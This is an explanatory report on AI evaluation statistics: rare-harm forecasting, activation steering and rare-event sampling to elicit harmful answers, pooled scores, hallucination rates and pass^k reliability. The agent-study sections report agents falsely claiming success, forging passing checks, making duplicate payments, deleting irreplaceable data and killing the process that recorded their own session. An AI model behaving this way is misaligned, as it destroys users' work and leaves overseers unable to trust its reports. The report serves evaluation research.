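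In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by a constant factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The factor is then three quarters, so the forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is 10^(−4.5), or about 1 in 30,000, and for the worst in 100,000 it is 10^(−3.4), or about 1 in 2,400.

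To test the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time.

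The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is larger than one would expect from these percentages. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. A line fitted to ten points is also sensitive to which queries are in the test.

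The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence. The method therefore errs on the safer side more often than not, but a developer who relied on it would still be falsely reassured about one time in three.

These accuracy figures are based on a stand-in for harm. Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. A harmful answer with different wording didn't count. In a smaller experiment, they sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, checked them for a keyword, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's elicitation probability would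 exceed one half.

The forecasts also assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because one prompt to one model generated both sets. But real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their approach when an attempt fails. A forecast made before release doesn't cover kinds of queries that were missing from the test.

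### One answer or 10,000

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test can miss when it collects only one answer per query. They gave five models with safety training 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse such requests. They first collected one greedy answer to each request, which is the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request with the usual randomness, and another model judged whether each one was harmful.

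| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to five requests. Under repeated sampling, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. A developer comparing them could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which is safer, depending on the number of samples.

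The right-hand column counts a request in full whether one of its 10,000 answers was harmful or all of them were. It is also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if every answer were harmless. The actual judge can't be that unreliable on every model's answers, since only 17.9% of requests had a flagged answer from Olmo. But it may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges of this kind are fallible.

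Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes too much computation for routine use, so the researchers used importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately less safe copy of the model under test. To make this copy, they compare the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on safe and unsafe examples and take the average difference. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely. This technique, called activation steering, requires no further training.

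The weight of an answer is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. Both probabilities are products over the answer's tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the steered model gives each of 100 tokens a probability just 5% higher than the original does, the answer's weight is 1/1.05^100, or about 0.008. To keep the weights from varying too much, Angell and colleagues keep the steered model close to the original. They can blend the two models' predictions, or let the steered model write only the opening and the original write the rest. An automatic search on a tenth of the requests chooses the settings.

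This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. However, its accuracy was checked only on requests for which 10,000 plain samples had produced at least one harmful answer. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, that many samples contain one harmful answer on average, so plain sampling gives only a very rough estimate to compare against. The method also produces far lower estimates, in one case 5 in a trillion, which nobody has confirmed.

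Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimated probability for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million for the original wording to 28% for the riskiest rewording. This makes the assumption behind Jones and colleagues' forecasts look harder to meet, because test queries may cover the right subjects and still give a badly wrong forecast if real users phrase their questions differently. Angell and colleagues' own forecasts for unseen queries were accurate, but they had randomly split a single pool of reworded requests into a test set and a deployment set.

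### Other methods and the access they need

Activation steering requires access to a model's weights, the numbers that define it, which outside evaluators usually don't have for leading commercial models. Several other 2026 methods have different requirements.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a technique that physicists use to study rare molecular events. They take a finished text, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They then accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours more extreme scores. Repeating this thousands of times produces texts that ordinary sampling would almost never reach, and a statistical correction estimates how rare they are. The method needs only the model's outputs, so an outsider could use it on a commercial model if the interface can continue a partly written text.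 They demonstrated it only on a tiny model that writes children's stories, and one of the rare events was a story that is very hard to read.

Readability works well as a score because it changes gradually, so the procedure can move towards harder texts in small steps. A score for whether an agent deleted a database has no intermediate values. It is zero for almost every run, so it doesn't show which runs came close. Dorman and colleagues say such cases need a smoother substitute score. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the method found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

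*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no proposal model. The method starts many answers at once with the original model and pauses at intervals to copy partial answers that look likely to turn harmful and drop some of those that don't. Copies split the weight of the answer they came from, so an answer with a weight of 0.01 might become four with a weight of 0.0025 each. The weight of a dropped answer passes to similar answers. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers, and it is unbiased even if the method misjudges which answers are likely to turn harmful.

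Liu and colleagues tested their method on three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B. Its estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method with the same number of samples. These failures were not especially rare, at 0.25% to 3.8% of answers, and each result comes from five runs. On a much rarer event, toxic text from a small story-writing model, the best version of Liu and colleagues' method was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. A version that used only the toxicity score, without the model's activations, was less efficient than plain sampling.

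The same researchers also produced an example of under-coverage when they built proposals for stories above a strict toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the samples. Angell and colleagues' method was within 3% of the reference value at the original threshold. At the lowest threshold its estimate was 58% too low, because the proposal had concentrated on extremely toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones that now counted. The researchers' own method stayed within about 14%. Evaluators can build a new proposal when they change the threshold, but they would have no reason to build one if they had overlooked a type of failure from the start.

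Yang and colleagues target much rarer events. They retrain a copy of the model to make the failure more common, and penalise the copy for moving too far from the original. They guide the training with a signal such as the probability of a command that must occur before the failure can happen, so they need no examples of the failure itself, whereas Angell and colleagues need some unsafe examples to steer towards. For events between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, Yang and colleagues' method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with the training counted.

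Those events were mostly of the form "this particular word appears in the text". Yang and colleagues chose them because they could calculate the true probabilities accurately. They used models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Results on real safety failures could be worse, because a guide signal is harder to design for a complex failure. If the signal leaves out one route to the failure, the copy will rarely take that route, and the penalty can't restore it.

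Parulekar and Liu work with activations instead of text. They split a very rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event becomes nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, they keep the activations closest to producing the target token and generate variations on them. This avoids the zero estimates that Wu and Hilton's text searches often gave, but some of the generated activations may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu have tested the method only on single tokens and on models with one to four layers.

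| Method | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Output probabilities, or many answers per query | Deployment queries that differ from test queries |
| Dorman and colleagues | Outputs only | Failures with no gradual score |
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights and unsafe examples | Failures unlike the examples |
| Liu and colleagues | Activations, for good results | Small savings on very rare events |
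| Yang and colleagues | Model weights and a guide signal | Routes to failure that the signal leaves out |
| Parulekar and Liu | Activations | Untested beyond tiny models and single tokens |

### Scoring the estimates

The choice of error measure can determine which of these methods ranks best. The table below applies three common measures to estimates of the same small probability.

| Estimate | Squared relative error | Squared error in powers of ten | Itakura–Saito loss |
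|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 10 times too low | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 10 times too high | 81 | 1 | 1.4 |

Squared relative error penalizes underestimates lightly. A method that always answered zero would score 1, while one that always gave three times the true rate would score 4, which is worse. Yang and colleagues reject this measure because an occasional huge overestimate can dominate the average, and a limited number of trials may not include one. They instead report the error, in powers of ten, that 95% of repeated estimates fall within. For GPT-2 and events rarer than 1 in 10 million, that error averaged 1.2, a factor of about 16.

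The Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used, penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates, but it is infinite when an estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu object that the adjustment uses the true probabilities, which no one would have in practice. Their own measure stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates.

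Which method did better depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When the two kinds of error counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method beat Wu and Hilton's best method on two of three models and tied on the other. When underestimates counted for much more, Wu and Hilton's did better because it tends to overestimate. For a catastrophic failure, an evaluator has good reason to penalize underestimates more heavily, since an overestimate leads to unnecessary precautions while an underestimate may lead to the release of a dangerous system.

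Even the reference values are unreliable for events this rare. If an event has a true probability of one in a billion, Wu and Hilton's 4 billion random inputs contain only about four occurrences. The relative standard error of the reference value is then about 48%, so small differences between methods on the rarest events mean little.

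## What is hidden when different groups, tasks and kinds of error are pooled?

Evaluators can find failures concentrated in a small group by breaking down the existing results by slice, without special sampling. A slice is a subset of cases that share a feature, such as a language, a type of task or a hospital.

### The overall score as a weighted sum

If the slices of a test don't overlap, overall accuracy A is the sum of each slice's accuracy a multiplied by its share w of the cases:

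A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Suppose a customer-service assistant receives 98% of its requests in English and answers 95% of those correctly. The other 2% are in Welsh. Its overall accuracy depends on the Welsh answers as follows:

- All Welsh answers right: 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 1.00 = 95.1%
- Half of them wrong: 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 94.1%

If Welsh speakers make up 2% of the test cases, a system that fails them half the time lowers its overall score by one percentage point. Failing them every time would lower it by only one more point, because a group of cases can never lower the overall score by more than its share of the total.

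The same arithmetic applies to upgrades. A one-point gain in English accuracy adds 0.98 points to the overall score, enough to cancel a 49-point fall in Welsh. If a new version raises English accuracy from 95% to 97% while Welsh accuracy drops from 50% to 10%, the overall score rises from 94.1% to 95.3%, so the developer will probably report an improvement.

The weight given to each kind of task can also decide which of two models ranks higher. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models tasks in a simulated world of nine apps, such as email and payments. Each task had a clean version and a version with up to four planted hazards, including a message from someone the user knows asking for a change the user didn't want. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6% of the clean tasks and 56.0% of the hazardous ones, while GPT-6 Astra completed 90.8%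 and 72.5%. At these rates, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher overall until about 26% of the tasks carry hazards, after which GPT-6 Astra does. Neither ranking is wrong, but a single score depends on the mix of tasks the test's designers chose.

Scores for small slices are noisy. In a test of 1,000 cases, a 2% slice contains 20. If its true accuracy is 50%, the standard error is about 11 points, compared with less than 1 point for the overall score. Checking many small slices also produces false alarms. Among 100 slices of 20 cases, all with a true accuracy of 94%, about three will score 80% or less by chance. An evaluator who finds a bad slice this way should test it again on new cases before drawing conclusions.

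### How a change of mix can reverse a comparison

Suppose a company replaces its support model and trusts the new one with harder requests.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 95% of 900 | 97% of 400 |
| Complex requests | 60% of 100 | 65% of 600 |
| All requests | 91.5% | 77.8% |

The new model is better at both kinds of request, yet its overall score is almost 14 points lower because most of its requests are now complex. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Applying the same weights to both models corrects for this. With half the requests simple and half complex, the old model would score 77.5% and the new one 81%.

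The paradox can't occur when two models answer the same fixed set of questions, because each slice then has the same weight for both models, so a model that is better on every slice must be better overall. It can occur when the mix of questions differs between the models, as it often does in live traffic. Revising a benchmark also changes the mix. In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its knowledge test, and most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed.

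*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains a real case of the paradox. The study used 2,518 runs by AI agents on software repairs, computer tasks in a terminal, and biological data analysis to test whether an agent that notices its first mistake is more likely to finish the task. Noticing made almost no difference in software work or in terminal tasks. In software work, agents recovered from 76% of mistakes whether they noticed them or not. In terminal tasks, they recovered from 18% of the mistakes they noticed and 16% of those they didn't.

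Pooling the runs makes it look as if agents recover less often when they notice their mistakes, which might suggest that they should stop checking their work. This happens because agents missed about three quarters of their mistakes in software work, where recovery is common, but noticed most of their mistakes in terminal tasks, where recovery is rare. If they noticed about three quarters of their terminal mistakes, as the paper's totals roughly imply, the pooled recovery rate is about 23% for noticed mistakes and 45% for unnoticed ones.

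### Groups that nobody had labelled

An evaluator can score a model on a slice of the data only after thinking to define that slice. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) shows that a single label can cover several groups of patients on which a model performs very differently, a problem known as hidden stratification.

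One example is a model for detecting pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.87. But doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray, and most of the diseased images showed one. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without. The model was therefore worse at finding untreated patients, the only ones who still needed a diagnosis. The original labels didn't record drains, so a radiologist had to review the images to reveal the gap.

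When the groups are known, an evaluator can report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy of any group, next to the average. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made this measure a training target in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds usually appeared against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the usual way averaged 97.3% accuracy, but only 60% on its worst group.

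Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it gives small groups little weight. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the error of whichever group was currently doing worst. This alone wasn't enough, because a large network can memorise its training examples and bring every group's training error close to zero, so they also limited how closely the network fitted the training data. Together, the changes raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on three datasets with little loss of average accuracy.

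Both the measure and the training method depend on which groups are listed. If Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had grouped their X-rays by age and sex, the worst-group score might have looked acceptable, because every group would have mixed patients with and without drains.

### Compressed models and changed answers

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. They may remove some of its weights, which is called pruning, or store each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. The usual check is whether accuracy stays about the same, but accuracy records only the net change:

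- Change in accuracy = share of answers that became right − share that became wrong
- Share of answers that flipped = share that became right + share that became wrong

If 5.5% of answers become right and 6% become wrong, accuracy falls by half a point while 11.5% of the answers have flipped.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained many copies of an image classifier, with and without pruning, and compared the most common answer from each group to find the images that pruning affected. They used many copies because even two networks trained in the same way disagree on some images. Moderate pruning barely changed overall accuracy, but the damage was concentrated in a small set of images, many of them unusual or from under-represented categories.

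In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in language models and named the changed answers "flips". Compressed models had nearly the same benchmark accuracy as the originals but answered many individual questions differently. They were also noticeably worse at open-ended conversation, which suggests that the flips reflected real damage and not just changes in which guesses happened to be right.

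How much compression harms a model seems to depend on how far the developer compresses it and what users do with it. *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five quantization methods on five models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Storing weights in 8 bits reduced accuracy by about 0.8% on average. With 4 bits, the losses reached 59% on some tasks with very long inputs, and they tended to be larger in languages other than English. On one task, a 4-bit method reduced the accuracy of Llama's 70-billion-parameter model by 32% but barely affected Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model. A developer who tests a compressed model only on short English questions therefore has little basis for releasing it to people who work with long documents in other languages.

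### Misses, false alarms and guesses

Accuracy also pools different kinds of error. Rahman and colleagues asked language models to judge whether each of 600 software runs contained a mistake. Human annotators had found a mistake in 306 of them. The counts below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 383 | 384 |
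| Flawed runs missed | 116 | 55 |
| Sound runs wrongly flagged | 101 | 161 |

Both judges are 64% accurate, and their counts of correct verdicts differ by at most one run. A team screening an agent's work before release would probably prefer GPT-5.5, which misses half as many flawed runs, while one that must investigate every alarm by hand might prefer Gemini because it raises fewer false alarms.

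Questions of fact raise a similar issue, because a model that doesn't know an answer can either admit it or guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that benchmarks which reward right answers and don't penalise wrong ones encourage models, and the companies that train them, to attempt everything. The firm's own knowledge test therefore distinguishes four outcomes: correct, incorrect, partly correct and not attempted. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, the test's "hallucination rate" is:

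incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The name could be misread as the share of all answers that are wrong.

In the first results from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied at 39% accuracy, but their hallucination rates, the share of the remaining questions they answered wrongly, were 64% and 81%. Out of 100 questions, Grok 4 gave about 39 wrong answers and GPT-5 about 49.

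Models now answer far more questions correctly, but they still differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in the current version. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on it, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must answer about 12% of questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, and this share is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. When they don't give a correct answer, they nearly always decline or give a partly correct one.

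A strong model can have a low rate. At its highest effort setting, Gemini 4 Carbon is close to the top of Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). But a low rate doesn't show that a model is useful. The next-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0%.

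The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves, because it is calculated only on the questions that each model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its rate is 25/50, or 50%. Its successor correctly answers 20 of the questions the first model declined, and still gets 25 wrong. It declines only 5, so its rate is 25/30, or 83%, even though the number of wrong answers hasn't changed.

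The net score avoids this problem by counting wrong answers out of all questions. But in a net score, each wrong answer cancels exactly one right answer. A model with 70 right and 30 wrong answers has a net score of 40, and so does a model that gets 40 right and declines the other 60. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the first model's true value is −80 and the second's is +40.

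The assumed cost also determines when a model ought to guess. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c and declining earns nothing, then answering with a probability p of being right pays off on average when:

p > c / (1 + c)

A pure accuracy score sets c, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. The net score sets c to 1, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 5, the threshold is 83%. A wrong answer can do more harm in a pharmacy than in a pub quiz, so no single scoring rule can suit both.

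Artificial Analysis includes accuracy and hallucination rate as separate components of its Intelligence Index, weighted at 10% and 5%. If both enter as percentages, the difference between a hallucination rate of 4% and one of 57% changes the index by about 2.7 points. A buyer who looks only at the index could easily overlook that difference.

A pass rate also counts a failure the same way whether or not the agent claims to have succeeded. Lia and Dipta recorded how often an agent's final message claimed success after it had failed. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 83.1% of clean tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra passed 81.8%, but Sonnet claimed success in 94% of its failed runs and Terra in 45%. At these rates, 1,000 tasks would produce about 159 false reports of success from Sonnet and about 82 from Terra.

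### Agents that pass while doing damage

A pass rate gives every pass the same weight, which can be more misleading than giving every failure the same weight. If an agent completes its task but destroys something along the way, the run still counts as a success. Two studies from September 2026 looked for such cases by grading agent runs a second time.

Lia and Dipta kept each task's original pass-or-fail check, which examines the state of the apps at the end of the run. They added a rule-based grader that also examines the log of every call the agent made and its messages to the user. This grader checks for seven kinds of misconduct or mishandling, such as obeying someone other than the user, changing an app that the task didn't involve, or claiming an action that never took place.

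The clearest gap between the two grades came from an ambiguous error. When the agent first tried to make a required change, such as a payment, the app returned an error that didn't show whether the change had gone through. The agent might pay twice if it retried without checking, or not pay at all if it gave up, so the only approach that works in both cases is to check the account first.

In one task, the user asked Claude Sonnet 5 to send $200 to each of eight coworkers and then email them. The first payment went through, but the app reported an error. On one attempt, the agent checked, found the payment and moved on to the other seven. On another, it paid the same coworker again, which emptied the account, so it had to charge the last payment to the user's card. Both attempts passed all 11 of the task's requirements. The original check missed the duplicate payment because it confirmed only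 who had been paid and that each payment was $200.

Across the 16 models, agents mishandled this error in 54% of the runs that contained it. On average, half of a model's mishandled runs still passed. The mistake often did no damage, because the app refused the repeated request or the repeat changed nothing. But in 41% of the mishandled runs the action took effect twice, and 21% of those runs passed. Multiplying 54%, 41% and 21% shows that 4.6% of all runs with the error passed even though the action took effect twice. That is roughly one in 11 of the runs with the error that passed.

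Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest ordinary pass rate and the least visible failures of this kind. It mishandled the error in only 11.8% of runs, far less often than most of the other models, but 93% of the runs it mishandled still passed. Its pass rate fell only from 96.6% to 96.2% when the researchers introduced the error, so the score barely reflected the problem.

The original check did catch most of the other misconduct. It marked as failed 84% of the runs in which an agent made changes in an app outside the task, for example by texting the user's new password to a friend who had asked for it. The pass rate therefore has some use as a safety measure, but how much misconduct it catches depends on which side effects the task designers thought to check for.

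The second grader seems reliable. It classified 21 scripted test runs correctly, and its results matched those of two language models, which were given 200 full runs, on at least 95% of the points compared. But the frequencies apply only once such an error has occurred, because Lia and Dipta planted one in every run of this kind. Real payment systems fail far less often.

Rahman and colleagues studied runs as they had happened, without planting anything in them. Two human annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Language models then classified the mistakes and audited all the runs for unsafe actions, including those in which the agent had solved its task. In one solved run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. In another, it killed the process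 recording its own session.

The audit flagged 65 unsafe actions. The main judge considered all of them unnecessary and 75% irreversible, and found that agents had acknowledged the risk in only 3% of cases. The most common actions were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). More than half of the 65 occurred in steps that the human annotators had marked as correct. This can happen because the annotators were asked whether a step led away from solving the task, and deleting someone else's data may not lead away from it.

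Most of these actions were in runs that failed anyway. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action. The paper's other totals imply about 1,150 solved runs, so the rate is between 0.3% and 1.2%. The two judges read the same text, so the gap between their counts shows that the definition of harm is still unsettled. Either rate would be alarming for an agent that completes thousands of tasks a day with access to the only copy of someone's work.

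Rahman and colleagues also found that some agents faked success by writing placeholder code in place of a solution, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. The paper gives no count of these cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Faking was most common in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic check to expose it, where users are also most likely to rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

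## Does a system that usually succeeds succeed every time?

Most benchmarks give a system one attempt at each task, so a pass may be partly luck. An agent that handles a refund request correctly may mishandle an identical one the next day. Evaluators have to repeat each task to find out how often this happens, and they have to decide how to combine the results.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Let p be the chance that a system succeeds at a particular task on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, three scores follow from averaging over all the tasks:

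- pass@1 = average of p
- pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = average of pᵏ

Ordinary accuracy is the share of single attempts that succeed. Two other measures cover repeated attempts: pass@k is the share of tasks that the system solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If a system has a 70% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it will succeed at least once in four attempts 99% of the time, but it will succeed in all four only 24% of the time.

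*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes pass@k as a test of whether retries can turn a failure into a success, and pass^k as a test of whether success is reproducible. pass@k suits a programmer who can run ten candidate solutions through automatic tests and keep one that works. A fall in pass@k can also be a sign that a model's answers are becoming less varied. pass^k suits an agent that handles the same kind of refund for thousands of customers and gets only one attempt at each.

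Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators estimate the scores from n attempts at each task, of which c succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If a system succeeds in five of six attempts at a task, its estimated pass^4 is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts avoid the failure. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 48%. That shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, because an observed rate that is too high by chance raises the result more than an equally low one reduces it.

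### Two systems with 98% accuracy

Suppose one system always fails the same 2% of tasks and always solves the rest, while a second system has a 2% chance of failing each attempt at any task.

| | Fixed failures | Random failures |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 98% | 98% |
| pass@4 | 98% | Almost 100% |
| pass^4 | 98% | 92% |
| pass^100 | 98% | 13% |

A test with one attempt per task can't tell these systems apart, since each will fail about 20 of 1,000 tasks. Milletarì and Kundu's formula for the variance of an average pass rate shows what repetition adds. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance is:

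(τ² + E[p(1 − p)] / N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of p between tasks. For the system with fixed failures, τ² is 0.0196 and the other term is zero. For the system with random failures, it is the other way round. With 1,000 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error is therefore 0.44 percentage points for both systems. With five attempts at each task, it falls to 0.20 points for the system with random failures but stays at 0.44 for the system with fixed failures. The evaluator can estimate the latter's accuracy on new tasks more precisely only by adding tasks.

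As with the two 70% agents in the first section, the system with fixed failures is usually easier to use safely, because the operator can send its known problem tasks to a human. The other system still has a 2% chance of failing at a task it has completed a hundred times. But the operator can only redirect problem tasks if they can recognise them when they arrive. Real requests seldom repeat word for word, so the operator needs a description of what the failures have in common, and may not find one. Fixed failures can also affect the same customers every time.

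An operator can reduce random failures by running a system several times and taking the majority answer. With three runs, the second system's accuracy rises from 98% to 99.9%, while the first system's doesn't improve. This method works for questions with a definite answer, but it doesn't help once an agent has sent the money or deleted the file.

Most real systems lie between these two. Pass^4 can't be higher than pass@1 or lower than its fourth power, so a system with a pass@1 of 98% must have a pass^4 between 92% and 98%. Pass^4 is nearer the top of that range when failures are concentrated in particular tasks and nearer the bottom when they are scattered.

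### Easy questions asked repeatedly

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) applied these measures to questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original and three variants that change names, wording or layout but require the same skill. The researchers ran 18 models on every prompt six times, without tools.

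Their strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on four attempts each, which makes 16 correct answers:

family pass^4 = product of pass^4 over the four prompts

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
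| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Opus refused 1.6% of the time, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its family pass^4 by 4.4 points, a small part of the 29.4-point gap.

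Random failures would have produced a figure much lower than 85.8%, so that figure is a poor measure of how erratic the best models are. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on each answer, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the system with fixed failures, since its pass@4 and pass^4 differ by less than half a point. It never solves about 2% of the prompts and almost always solves the others. GPT-6.2 Sol solved slightly more prompts at least once, although the difference is within the margin of error, but there were fewer that it solved every time.

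Much of the drop from pass^4 to family pass^4 comes from grouping prompts into families. A model that always fails one prompt in a family of four and always solves the other three scores 75% on pass^4 and zero on family pass^4. Across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall in family pass^4 to prompts a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half to prompts it sometimes solved.

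The researchers conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because nearly every model solves nearly every family at least once in 16 answers. This is weak evidence, since one correct answer to one of four prompts doesn't show that a model can solve the other three. Among the top 12 models, most failing families had exactly one troublesome prompt, and it was often the same prompt for different models. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, but the researchers had checked this family by hand, and an audit of wrong answers across the benchmark found only 3% that might be defensible.

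About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Language models assigned these causes, and two different judges produced almost the same share. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, which only partly explains the high share of visual errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

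### What it means to choose prompts that models have failed

Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and a variant only if at least one of seven models did. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple and needed no expertise, and that a failure would look absurd. The team then removed families that fewer than three of four people could solve, and families with ambiguous wording or doubtful answers. This cut the number of families from 315 to 136. Finally, they dropped one variant from each family, usually the one that was easiest for the models.

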